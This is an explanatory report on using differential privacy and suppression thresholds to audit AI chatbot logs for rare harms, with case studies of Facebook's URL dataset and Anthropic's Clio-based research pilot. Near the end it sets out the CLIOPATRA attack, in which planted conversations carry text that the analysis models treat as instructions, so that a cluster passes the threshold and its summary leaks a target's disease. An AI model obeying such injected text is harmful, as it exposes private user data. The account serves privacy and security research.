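The "below" answers together use only ε₁ of the privacy budget, however many there are. In a run where all 1,000 categories come out below, adding a conversation to the log would raise each count by at most 1. If the noisy threshold were also 1 higher, every category would still come out below. That single shift covers all the categories at once, and it changes the probability of the threshold noise by at most a factor of e^(ε₁). Each "above" answer uses a further ε₂/c, so the total is ε₁ + ε₂. *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* (2016) notes that under ordinary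 composition, every question on the list would use some of the budget.

With ε = 1, a cutoff of c = 1 and the budget divided equally, both kinds of noise have scale 2. A threshold of about 20 keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%, and a category with about 27 incidents triggers the alarm 95% of the time, unless an earlier false alarm has ended the search. With Gaussian noise on all 1,000 counts, a category would need 740 incidents. *Unbounded Differentially Private Quantile and Maximum Estimation* (2023) shows that exponential noise, which is never negative and varies less, can replace the Laplace noise. About 23 incidents are then enough.

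The reduction in required incidents shrinks as the auditor asks for more alarms, because the noise on each count grows with the cutoff c. With the division of the budget that Lyu and colleagues recommend, a cutoff of ten requires about 146 incidents per category. At a cutoff of about 60, the requirement returns to 740, and the auditor would learn more from all 1,000 Gaussian counts. Accepting a small δ slows the growth. According to *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020), the amount of data needed to answer c meaningful questions out of a stream of m questions then grows roughly as √c · log m.

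If the chatbot often writes insults, that category will use up one of the alarms the cutoff allows, which the auditor would rather have kept for explosives. The technique allows a different threshold for each question, so the auditor can set a high threshold for insults and a low one for explosives. *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026) includes this feature in its statement of the problem. It also helps to check the gravest harms first, before milder ones can end the search.

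An "above" answer doesn't tell the auditor how many incidents there were. To release that count, the trusted party has to draw new noise and use more of the privacy budget. It can't simply release the noisy count from the comparison, because that would reveal that the secret threshold lies below that number, and the "below" answers use almost none of the budget only while the threshold stays secret.

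Researchers have published this mistake and others like it. Of the six versions that Lyu and colleagues examined, only two provided the privacy they promised, and three did not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) later gave a machine-checked proof for a version in which all the questions are fixed in advance. A regulator would be wise to require such a proof for the software it runs.

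### Not knowing which harm to look for

When the whole list is known beforehand, Lyu and colleagues recommend the exponential mechanism instead. It picks one category at random, heavily favoring those with high counts. For counts like these, the probability of picking a category with q incidents is proportional to e^(εq).

Suppose one category has 20 incidents and the other 999 have none. If the auditor spends half the budget on choosing a category, the one with incidents has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, against a combined weight of 999 for the rest. The mechanism picks it about 96% of the time. Since the mechanism always picks a category, even from a log with no incidents, the auditor spends the other half on a noisy count of the chosen category. Together, the two steps have 95% power at 20 incidents. If the auditor spends two-thirds of the budget on the choice, 16 incidents are enough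 for the same power.

Counting the conversations that have at least one of the 1,000 labels uses even less of the budget. Because this is a single count, five incidents are enough for detection at ε = 1. The auditor learns that something on the list happened, but not what. That may be all a regulator needs for some purposes, such as deciding whether to open an investigation.

Both methods work only if none of the listed behaviors should ever happen. If the list includes insults and the log contains 20,000 of them, the exponential mechanism would select insults, and 20 explosives recipes would make no visible difference to the total.

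For δ = 0, the chain argument for a single count also limits how well any method could do. If a procedure names at most one category, and names none at least 95% of the time when the log has no incidents, then at least one of the 1,000 categories is named no more than 0.005% of the time on that log. Each incident in that category can raise its chance of being named by at most a factor of e^ε. Reaching 50% takes at least 9.2/ε incidents, and going from there to 95% takes at least another 2.3/ε. The auditor already achieves this total of 11.5/ε when labels don't overlap. With a million categories the minimum would be 18.4/ε, so at ε = 1, making the list a thousand times longer raises it from 12 incidents to 19.

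Steinke and Ullman (2017), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Selection*, proved a more general result that also covers δ > 0. In their setting each person has d yes/no traits, and a procedure must find k traits that are among the most common in the population. Without privacy, the number of people it needs grows as log d. With differential privacy it has to grow at least as fast as

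√k · log d

and with δ = 0 it grows as k · log d. The limit holds even for procedures that are allowed large errors. In a second version, where the task is to separate common traits from less common ones, it holds even if the number of false positives is a constant fraction of the number of true ones.

The theorem concerns fairly common traits and leaves the constants unspecified, so it doesn't directly give a number of incidents. It does show that the amount of data an auditor needs grows only logarithmically with the number of harms that might have occurred, but that identifying a hundred harms instead of one multiplies that amount by about ten. No algorithm can avoid this increase.

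The theorem doesn't address dangers nobody has thought of, because private selection chooses from a list that somebody has already written. A person reading transcripts can notice such a danger, but an auditor working under a privacy budget can't find it at any ε, because without a category it has no count.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

An auditor who sees a high count for explosives will want to know when the incidents happened and in which languages, but couldn't have planned these questions because they depend on the first answer. Steinke proves that the composition rules still apply to questions chosen this way, provided that each one satisfies its own guarantee whatever the earlier answers were. For the most part, the budget for each question can depend on earlier answers too, as long as the total stays within the limit.

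Auditors can use less of the privacy budget by phrasing follow-up questions as counts over non-overlapping groups. Each conversation begins in only one month, so twelve monthly counts together use no more of the budget than one count. The same is true of counts by language if the software assigns one language to each conversation. A breakdown by month followed by another by language uses as much of the budget as two counts.

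The auditor has to keep some budget in reserve, which weakens the first round. Halving the budget for the 1,000 overlapping counts nearly doubles the number of incidents that can go undetected. But using the whole budget at once is riskier. If a journalist reveals in June that a certain jailbreak was circulating in January, an auditor who used up the January log's budget in February can't check that log for it.

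Noise has an unexpected benefit when people query the same data repeatedly, which tends to turn up patterns that are only accidents of that data. Canonne and colleagues mention that differential privacy also protects against this, because an answer that barely depends on any single record can't depend much on accidental details.

### Auditing again and again

Steinke shows how repeated statistics can reveal private information, using the example of an employer that can see how many of its employees are receiving prenatal care. If the total rises by one on the day a new employee starts work, the employer has learned something private about her. A running total of incidents in a log can reveal private information in the same way, so every update needs its own noise and its own share of the budget.

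Suppose a regulator asks one question about the same log every week for a year, with a total budget of ε = 1. Each audit gets 1/52 of the budget, and the minimum detectable count rises from five incidents to about 240. The regulator would do much better to ask each week only about that week's new conversations. Under record-level privacy, these weekly logs don't overlap, so each audit can use the full ε = 1 and detect as few as five incidents in a week.

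Weekly audits are weaker when incidents are spread across the year. If one incident occurs each week, each audit has only a 13.6% chance of detecting it. The auditor can add up the 52 noisy counts without using more of the privacy budget, but the total then has noise with a standard deviation of about ten. This total can detect 34 or more incidents with 95% power, whereas a single count at the end of the year would need only five. Both methods would therefore detect 52 incidents. If there were only 20, the sum of the weekly counts would exceed its alarm threshold about 62% of the time, while a single yearly count would almost certainly detect them.

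Under user-level privacy, the budget does not reset each week, because many of the same people come back. If each week's analysis used ε = 1, someone who used the chatbot every week would be exposed to a total of ε = 52 by the end of the year. Keeping that total at 1 would limit each week to ε = 1/52, even though every conversation is new.

If a behavior began with a model update, the auditor may also want to know when it began. Canonne and colleagues showed that a private procedure can locate the change to within about the number of conversations a private test needs to tell the old rate from the new one. For a behavior that jumps from never to once in a million conversations, at ε = 0.1, that is on the order of ten million conversations, or a day of traffic for a large service. This would often be precise enough to identify the update responsible.

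Some long-running monitors might watch a series of private checks rather than count anything themselves. Each check raises a flag with some probability, and the monitor stops at the first check whose probability is too high. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2026) proved that such a monitor must lose accuracy as the number of checks grows. For 1,000 checks with ε = 0.1 each, an overall ε of 1 and a 5% chance of error, the paper's bound implies that a monitor that always stops for a check with a flag probability of 50% can reliably ignore only checks below about 19%. With a million checks, that figure falls to about 10%. The auditor can hold it steady by giving each check a smaller budget as the series gets longer, but this makes the checks noisier.

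### Looking at a random sample

Instead of processing the whole log, the trusted party could draw a secret random sample and answer from that. This strengthens privacy, because any given conversation is probably not in the sample. If each conversation has a chance p of inclusion and the procedure applied to the sample satisfies ε, then Steinke shows that the whole process satisfies

ε′ = ln(1 + p · (e^ε − 1))

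When ε is small, a guarantee of ε on a sample containing a fraction p of the log gives a guarantee of about p · ε for the full log. With a 1% sample, a guarantee of ε′ = 0.1 for the full log allows ε = 2.44 on the sample, which requires far less noise.

Sampling makes rare incidents harder to detect, even though it allows less noise. At ε′ = 0.1, a single count over the full log detects 46 incidents with 95% power. A 1% sample of a log with 46 incidents would contain none of them about 63% of the time, and reducing the noise can't recover incidents that weren't sampled. With both the sampling and the remaining noise, the log would need about 410 incidents for the sample to reveal them with 95% power.

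Choosing a different sampling rate can't turn this into a gain, because the whole process, including the sampling, satisfies ε′ and is therefore subject to the same limit of about 4.6/ε′ incidents. Sampling may still be necessary if the software that recognizes an incident takes too much computation to run on every conversation. In that case, a simpler filter that passes every suspicious conversation to that software would be better than a random sample, since it saves most of the same computation without discarding the incidents.

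## Facebook's link data for outside researchers

Nobody has yet reported an AI audit that works under a privacy budget, but academics have studied Facebook data under one. Since 2019, Facebook has given them differentially private statistics on the web links its users saw, clicked and shared, for research on misinformation. The dataset's problems are unusually well documented.

The project began in 2018, after it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up an organization, Social Science One, to decide which academics would get access. King and Persily recall in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they expected the work to take two months and it took twenty. Facebook argued that European privacy law and a US consent decree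 could prevent it from sharing data about individuals, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed but accepted differential privacy as "a technological solution to a political problem".

The first release, in 2019, covered little more than public shares, fact-checkers' ratings and users' complaints. In February 2020 Facebook (2020) replaced it with a much larger one, which described how people had interacted with 38 million links.

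### Rows, cells and protected actions

Each row of the main table describes one link in one country in one month, for users of the same age bracket, gender and, in the United States, political leaning, which Facebook estimated from the pages people followed. Each cell gives the number of users in that group who did a particular thing, such as viewing the link, clicking on it or liking a post that contained it. The *URL Shares FAQ* from Meta, Facebook's parent company, puts the 2020 version at 635 billion rows, or about 17,000 per link. The table includes rows in which nobody did anything, because leaving them out would reveal that somebody had done something in every remaining row.

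Facebook added Gaussian noise to the counts of user actions. The noise on likes has a standard deviation of 22, according to Meta's *Statistical modeling using svinfer*, a guide to its analysis software. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021) explain in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* that facts about the link itself, such as its fact-check rating and the time of its first post, are exact.

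The protected unit was one user taking one kind of action on one link. If someone liked the same link five times, Facebook counted only the first like. With noise of 22, an observer who knew everything else in the data could detect a particular like with only 5.5% power at a 5% false alarm rate. That hid the like about as well as ε = 0.1 hides one conversation. But someone who liked a thousand links had a thousand protected units, and an observer who knew which links to check could detect the whole set with about 42% power at the same false alarm rate.

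Simon Hegelich, a political scientist in Munich whose team had access to the data, argued on the blog Political Data Science (2020) that the noise protected nobody. His reason was that one anonymous like among 3,000 could have come from any of 125 million users. This overlooks an observer who already knows about the other 2,999, which is the situation differential privacy is designed for. He also pointed out that the noise rules out conclusions about small samples or individual links. This objection is harder to dismiss, because disinformation campaigns tend to involve few links.

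### Correcting for the noise

King had been working on the statistical side of this problem with Georgina Evans, also at Harvard. Besides making results less precise, noise can make a relationship look weaker or stronger than it is, or reverse its sign. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) shows how to remove these biases using the amount of noise added, which Facebook publishes.

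Suppose a researcher wants to know how shares rise with likes across 10,000 cells. Half the cells have no likes and the other half have 44, and every cell has half as many shares as likes, so the true slope is 0.5. For simplicity, only the likes have noise. The slope in a linear regression is the covariance of likes and shares divided by the variance of likes:

242/484 = 0.5

The noise has nothing to do with the shares, so it leaves the covariance at about 242. But it adds its own variance, 22² = 484, to the variance of the likes. A researcher who ignores the noise gets

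242/(484 + 484) = 0.25

which is half the true slope. Subtracting the known noise variance from the denominator brings the estimate back to 0.5. The price is a wider interval. The uncorrected slope has a 95% interval of about ±0.004 around the wrong value, while the corrected slope has one of about ±0.017 around the right value.

The average number of likes needs no correction, because the noise averages out to zero. The true average is 22, and over 10,000 cells the noise typically moves the measured average by only 22/√10,000, or 0.22.

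None of this helps with a single cell, because there is nothing to average. The researcher knows how large the noise usually is, but not how large it was in that cell. If the cell shows 10, the true number of likes could easily be anything from 0 to 53. A method that could recover the exact count would also reveal whether a particular person had liked the link, so the privacy guarantee rules it out.

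A single cell needs about 72 likes to be distinguished from zero with 95% power at a 5% false alarm rate. A link's monthly total for the whole United States needs far more, because it is the sum of 126 cells (seven age brackets, three genders and six political categories, including "undefined"), each with its own noise. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation of about 247, so the link needs roughly 810 likes. Because each like falls in only one cell, Facebook could have published the monthly total instead of the breakdown with the same privacy guarantee and a noise standard deviation of 22, and 72 likes would have been enough. The breakdown gave researchers demographic detail about popular links but made unpopular links harder to detect.

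In practice, Bailey and colleagues could estimate total US views of Fox News links precisely, at between 22.2 and 22.3 billion. Their estimate was much less precise for 130 links from one small site, all rated false or partly false by fact-checkers, with a 95% interval of 560,000 to 2 million views.

Many researchers have responded by leaving out the small sites and links. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) drew its news sites from the most-viewed 1% of domains, partly because less popular ones "offer little usable signal". A team described in NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* analyzed only links with more than 2,395 shares. These choices are sensible for studying what most people see, but they exclude the cases an auditor looking for rare harms needs.

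### The links that never appeared

Evans and King's correction adjusts for noise in the dataset's cells, but most links were left out of the dataset entirely. To be included, a link needed about 100 public shares by different users. Facebook added Laplace noise of scale 5 to each link's share count before applying this threshold, so a link with 90 shares had about a 7% chance of being included, and a link with 50 had about one chance in 44,000.

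Hegelich asked why Facebook needed such a rule if the noise already guaranteed privacy. One reason is that the dataset includes the address of every link. Some links lead to a family photo album or a personal payment page, and no amount of noise in the click counts would hide those addresses. Under differential privacy, a link that only one person ever shared can appear with probability at most δ, as can the transcript of a single conversation.

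The noise also makes the threshold of 100 look less arbitrary. Facebook's staff later counted 16.2 billion links before the threshold and 38.2 million after it, and the excluded links averaged barely more than one public share each. If each had exactly one, the noise would push about 20 of them past a threshold of 100, compared with about 450,000 past a threshold of 50.

In *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021) discovered a large side effect of the rule by comparing the dataset with a much smaller one from the market research company Nielsen, which records every web address that a representative panel of Americans visits on desktop computers. Facebook adds a tag to the addresses people reach through its news feed, so the researchers could pick out those visits. They drew a random sample of 1,000 from December 2018 and sorted the websites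 with the same lists they used for Facebook's data, including 624 sites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as sources of false, low-quality or extremely partisan news.

| Share of clicks, December 2018 | Nielsen sample | Facebook dataset | Nielsen links that were also in the Facebook dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 10% | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 38% | 39% |
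| Not news | 74% | 52% | 55% |

Fake news had four times the share of clicks in Facebook's dataset that it had in the Nielsen sample. Noise averages out over so many links that it can't explain the difference, but the threshold can explain most of it. Allen and colleagues looked up each Nielsen link in Facebook's dataset and found 84% of the fake news links, 50% of the other news links and 23% of the rest. Multiplying each group's share of Nielsen clicks by the fraction of its links that were found gives 2.1% for fake news, 12% for other news and 17% for the rest. These add up to about 31%, so the threshold alone raises fake news from 2.5% of clicks to about 7%.

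People post fake news publicly hoping others will pass it on, but they may click on a shoe ad without sharing it with anyone. Shopping links therefore made up 7.7% of clicks in the Nielsen data but 1.0% in Facebook's. Allen and colleagues warn that narrowly targeted fundraising ads would be similarly underrepresented.

The Nielsen sample has only about 25 fake news clicks, so the 2.5% could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5% to 3.5%. But Facebook's researchers checked the finding against complete internal records and saw the same kind of distortion. Links that fact-checkers had rated false accounted for 0.091% of all public shares without the threshold and 0.185% with it.

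Their figures also show that the threshold removed 29,200 of the 37,860 false links, or 77%, yet the remaining links accounted for more than 99% of the public shares of false links. The threshold therefore has almost no effect on measurements of how widely false stories spread, but an auditor who needs to know whether a particular story ever circulated would usually find no trace of it. AI companies that publish statistics about chatbot use also apply suppression thresholds, and a dangerous request that only a few people make is more like the removed links than the ones that remained.

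Allen and colleagues would prefer to drop the threshold and rely on differential privacy alone. For links whose mere appearance could violate someone's privacy, they suggest naming the website but not the full address. That would preserve totals for whole websites, but researchers still couldn't study a rare link individually.

### A threshold that moved with the news feed

Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, and his co-authors found that researchers couldn't trust even the trends in the data, because the threshold didn't always remove the same proportion of links. In *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* (2022), they compared monthly shares and comments in 46 countries from 2017 to 2021. Countries with very different politics and news followed nearly identical curves, even when the team counted only links popular in each country.

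They suggest that the common cause was Facebook's ranking of posts. In 2018 the company began favoring posts likely to provoke comments and reshares, and it later adjusted the formula several times. Such changes alter how many links reach 100 shares. Of 1,000 links with 90 public shares each, about 70 would enter the dataset by chance. If a new ranking formula gave every link 20% more shares, about 900 would enter, roughly thirteen times as many.

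According to Giglietto's team, this is why the dataset seems to show a surge of activity at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the apparent surge was the end of a rise that had started in mid-2019. Their explanation rests on timing and leaked company documents, since outsiders can't see the links below the threshold, but it is hard to think of another reason why the figures for 46 countries would move together for years. AI audits could have a similar problem if a developer changed its product in a way that made some kind of conversation slightly less common, because the category could drop below a suppression threshold and seem to disappear.

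### Half the users were missing

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had accidentally left about half of its US users out of the data. The data covered only users who engaged with political pages enough for the company to estimate their leanings, according to the New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). By then at least 110 researchers had received the data, according to press coverage quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Bailey and colleagues had published their paper only two weeks earlier and had to add a note that it described half the population.

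Giglietto discovered the mistake by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published separately about its most popular content, Andrew Feinberg reported in *The Independent*. Those figures came from a transparency report that Facebook had released in August, as Engadget noted. Nobody had found the error by studying the dataset alone, and without the report it might have lasted much longer.

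The error went unnoticed because researchers had no correct total to compare the data with. As Fraxanet and colleagues point out, the dataset doesn't say how many different users it covers. Such a comparison would have revealed the missing half despite the noise, because totals for the whole country were easily accurate enough. The privacy guarantee didn't expose the error either, since a program that discards half the users and then adds noise to the rest satisfies the same definition.

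Allen and colleagues had already published a clue to the omission. In their comparison, the threshold explained a fake news share of 7%, but Facebook's dataset showed 10%. The gap could have had an innocent cause, such as the absence of mobile phones from the Nielsen data. In a 2022 addendum, they repeated the analysis with the corrected data and got exactly 7%. The missing users clicked on fake news less often than the others, so omitting them had made Facebook look worse than it was, which makes deliberate deception unlikely.

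An auditor of an AI company would need similar outside figures, such as an independent count of conversations, to check that a log was complete, but these would reveal only large omissions. If a faulty filter removed ten conversations about nerve agents from a log of ten million, the totals would still look right.

### The dataset today

The dataset still exists, but its data are getting old. Meta promised to update it every January and July, yet in late 2025 Meta's *Overview of URL Shares data tables* still listed June 2022 as the last month of user interactions. In June 2026, Meta's *URL Shares dataset* page still described access for approved researchers, who can download a few of the tables but must analyze the detailed ones on Meta's servers. This restriction makes it hard for other scientists to check their results. Bailey and colleagues also noted that Facebook could change the data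 or withdraw access at any time.

In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) studied how shares translated into views for 130,448 widely circulated links. They found that links with strongly partisan audiences got fewer views than their shares would predict, and that this penalty doubled during Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 election. They also note that no other major social media company has given researchers a dedicated dataset for the period.

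## Outside researchers and Claude conversations

Outsiders have also studied real conversations with an AI model, though without a privacy budget. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published the first results of a pilot in which three research groups asked their own questions about Claude conversations. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. A model answered each question for each conversation, and the researchers saw only counts and short descriptions of the answers, not the conversations themselves.

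The software behind this, Anthropic Insights, protects users mainly by leaving out small groups. That works well for studies of common behavior, but an auditor looking for rare dangerous behavior needs to see those small groups.

### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic used to call the software Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described its main steps:

1. The software draws a random sample of conversations.
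2. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
3. If the question is open-ended, the software groups answers with similar meanings into clusters. If it is multiple-choice, the software counts the answers.
4. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. This minimum is its suppression threshold.
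5. A larger model reads some of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
6. Another model rates each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and the software removes those that could identify a person or a specific group.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running the software on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. They tested it on about 19,500 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category. Accuracy fell to 84% on invented conversations about harmful topics, which they attribute partly to the quality of the test data.

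None of these steps provides differential privacy. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to rich written descriptions, so they measured privacy instead. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, a model rated about 10% of the raw text as containing private information. The share fell to 1.5% for the first summaries and zero for the final cluster descriptions.

This is good evidence about ordinary conversations, but it puts no limit on what unusual ones could reveal. If the threshold is 50, a cluster of 49 conversations never appears in the results, but adding one more makes it appear every time. Under differential privacy, a cluster that never appears with 49 conversations could appear with 50 with probability at most δ.

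### Different rules for safety work

When Anthropic's own staff use the software to look for misuse, they switch off the suppression threshold and the privacy check on summaries, and they can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorized employees can see these results, and some of them may also read flagged conversations, much as vetted outside auditors might in a secure environment.

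Tamkin and colleagues describe three groups of accounts that Anthropic caught this way. One was producing keywords for search-engine spam. Each conversation looked harmless, and the abuse became visible only when many accounts asked for the same thing. Another group used an identical complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and a third was reselling access to Claude. Staff also ran the software to look for problems they hadn't predicted, once after Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer and again before the 2024 US elections.

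They also used it to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. In a sample of 500,000 conversations, they looked for clusters that one system flagged and the other did not. The classifiers had missed translations of sexually explicit text and had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

All of these were patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues write that even with the threshold off, the software is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", and they give a single case of extreme misuse as an example. The software also can't prove that a behavior is absent. The researchers kept the number of clusters secret because someone could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

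### The 2026 pilot

The three groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Stanford studied how people work with Claude, and Oxford studied how they feel while using it. METR is estimating how much time programmers save with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None of the groups was looking for rare dangers.

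According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. The samples covered only consumer accounts, not business subscriptions or the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. An auditor with the same access would therefore learn nothing about misuse through those channels.

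Anthropic drew the samples and ran the software on its own servers. Its contracts let it review the work for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that could help people break its rules, but the researchers were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. As with Facebook's data, the researchers had to trust the company to give them a complete and correct sample.

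The Stanford team couldn't read Claude conversations, so they first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with other chatbots (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*). For each question, they labeled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with a model's. The labels matched only 56% of the time at first, so the team rewrote the questions until the labels matched on every conversation. They then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations to check that the answers varied enough to be useful.

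Ten conversations are too few to show that a question works reliably. Even if the team had tested the final wording on ten new conversations and found no mistakes, the error rate could still have been as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The test would be even less useful for a rare danger, since ten random conversations would almost certainly include no incidents. An auditor would need a separate set of known or invented incidents to test whether the model detects them. WildChat also contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic says that some questions worked well on WildChat but gave misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

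Anthropic's staff then read every cluster description before sharing it. They redacted or removed 1.9% of Stanford's clusters, 3.33% of Oxford's and 1.8% of METR's. The affected clusters contained between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations. The Oxford figure excludes one question that Anthropic withdrew because its wording had probably produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic says it shared most descriptions of misuse and held back only those that explained how users got around its safeguards. This is a reasonable precaution for public data, but an auditor checking whether the safeguards work would want those clusters and would get only a brief note on why they were missing.

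Stanford's closest measure of misuse comes from its data on friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down. Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7% of conversations and traced 0.6% of those cases to users with adversarial intentions. That is about 750 conversations, or one in 335 overall, which is common compared with the dangers an auditor might be looking for.

The process took about six months, and Anthropic calls it slow and resource-intensive. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks as they see results, but the outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. An auditor who found a worrying cluster under such a system would have trouble asking a follow-up question about it.

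### What 250,000 conversations can show

If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 contains 2.5 incidents on average and has a 92% chance of containing at least one. The sample is therefore large enough for a first look, but the suppression threshold limits what the auditor can see. The pilot's appendix doesn't state the threshold. If it were 50, for example, a behavior would have to occur about once in 5,000 conversations before the auditor could expect to see it.

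This limit is approximate because the number of incidents in a sample varies by chance. A behavior that occurs once in 4,000 conversations has a 95% chance of producing at least 50 incidents in the sample, and one that occurs once in 6,400 has a 5% chance. For a behavior that occurs once in 100,000, the chance is effectively zero.

In an in-house Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the same software to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for ways the chatbot might undermine people's judgment, for example by confirming their delusions. They found a severe risk of distorting a user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Tech Digest gives the rate as one in 1,300 and reports another sign of harm at one in 6,000. A sample the size of the pilot's would contain about 190 cases of the first and 42 of the second, so the second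 would fall below a threshold of 50. The in-house sample would contain about 250 cases of the second.

The easiest remedy is a larger sample. To have a 95% chance of collecting 50 incidents of a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, an auditor needs about 6.2 million conversations. At 2024 prices, asking one question about all of them would cost around $3,000. A larger sample doesn't help if only ten incidents ever happened, or if they all came from one account, since the threshold also requires a minimum number of accounts.

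A threshold of 50 is roughly as strict as a budget of ε = 0.1 used on one count, which needs 46 incidents for 95% power. With 30 incidents, however, the noisy count would still raise an alarm about 75% of the time, while the threshold would always hide them. Above the threshold, the software adds no noise.

A threshold also stays the same however many questions the researchers ask. Stanford asked 17 and received 891 clusters and 136 tables, one for each pair of questions. Each conversation adds one to a cell in every table. To release the tables under a total budget of ε = 1, with Laplace noise and δ = 0, Anthropic would have needed to add noise of scale 136 to every cell. An auditor looking at a single cell would then need about 630 incidents to detect the behavior.

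### How rare incidents disappear into larger clusters

The calculation so far assumes that the incidents form their own group, as they would if the auditor asked a yes/no question about that behavior. With an open-ended question, the incidents may never form a separate cluster for the threshold to remove.

Stanford's question about what users wanted produced 185 clusters, averaging about 1,350 conversations each. Suppose three conversations about making a nerve agent are in a chemistry homework cluster of that size. In the 2024 version of the software, the model that writes the summary receives a random sample of 50 answers from the cluster, which has about an 11% chance of including an answer from any of the three. The model is also instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the answers, not just one or two. The auditor would probably read a summary about students asking for help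 with chemistry.

Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to pass the threshold, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but the software puts each conversation in only one cluster per question. A dangerous request at the end of a long chat about gardening could therefore count as gardening. However, Tamkin and colleagues found that when the model left part of a long conversation out of its summary, it usually kept the most harmful part.

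The same bias makes the clusters an unreliable measure of how common a harm is. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and may call correct legal information "uncredentialed legal advice". If the model is asked what Claude did wrong and can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every conversation. Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how often something happens, and open-ended clusters for understanding what it looks like. An auditor looking for a known danger should therefore ask about it directly.

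### Working out a suppressed count

A multiple-choice question can reveal a number that the threshold was supposed to hide. In Anthropic's example, 70% of users in a cluster of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% showed medium. If the only other option is "high", exactly one conversation must belong there, even though the software left that number out.

An auditor could use the same trick. Suppose the results for the yes/no question "Did Claude give working instructions for a weapon?" show 249,997 "no" answers out of 250,000 conversations. The auditor could subtract to find three incidents. This works only if the published numbers are precise enough. Rounding to whole percentages would give 100% "no" and hide the three incidents. They would be easier to find in a table for a small cluster, where a single conversation can change the result by a whole percentage point.

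Anthropic knows that subtraction can reveal the count in a hidden small category, and doesn't consider this a privacy violation unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. A privacy budget prevents this exact recovery in every case. Without one, subtraction finds a single incident with certainty if the labels are right. Auditors shouldn't rely on this method, because a company can block it by rounding its figures or by hiding a second category along with the small one.

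### The Imperial College audit and CLIOPATRA

Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic asked specialists at Imperial College London to try to break the results' privacy protections. The team had two weeks, the finished clusters and $1,000 of credit for using Claude. They identified no users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic said it would raise its minimum cluster sizes "substantially" in future studies to make such links less likely.

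The Imperial team could look only for leaks in existing results. An attacker could also start earlier, by holding chatbot conversations that the software will later analyze. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that this can work. The attacker knows a few facts about the target and writes many conversations similar to the one the target probably had, so that the software groups them with it. The fake conversations also contain text that the software's models treat as instructions. The resulting cluster is big enough to pass the threshold, but only one of its conversations is real, and the summary may reveal what the target said.

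Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of the software, not Anthropic's own system. They mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, used a minimum cluster size of 50, and tried to find out which of 47 diseases each invented patient had. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. A model given only those facts identified the correct disease 22% of the time.

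In the paper's headline result, the attack extracted the disease from up to 65% of the conversations, and nearly every answer was correct. That result came from a copy running on Qwen models, which Anthropic's instructions were not designed for. With Claude models, the attack gave an answer for only 17% of the patients, but all of those answers were correct. Unlike someone who guesses right 22% of the time, this attacker knows which answers to believe.

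The attack became much harder as the number of conversations grew. In a later experiment where the attacker knew five symptoms, the success rate with Claude models fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 2% among 100,000. Even a 2% success rate is a serious failure for the affected patients if the software is supposed to protect everyone.

Across all the models, the attack extracted a disease from 163 clusters, and the automatic privacy check flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score because it treated age, gender and symptoms as general information. This weakens the 2024 evidence that the final descriptions contained nothing private, because that evidence came from the same kind of check.

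### Is the attack realistic?

Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but so difficult that the effort is "far out of proportion to the reward". An outsider wouldn't know when a study was taking place or what researchers would be studying. The fake conversations would also have to get into the random sample, form a cluster, and pass automated and human review.

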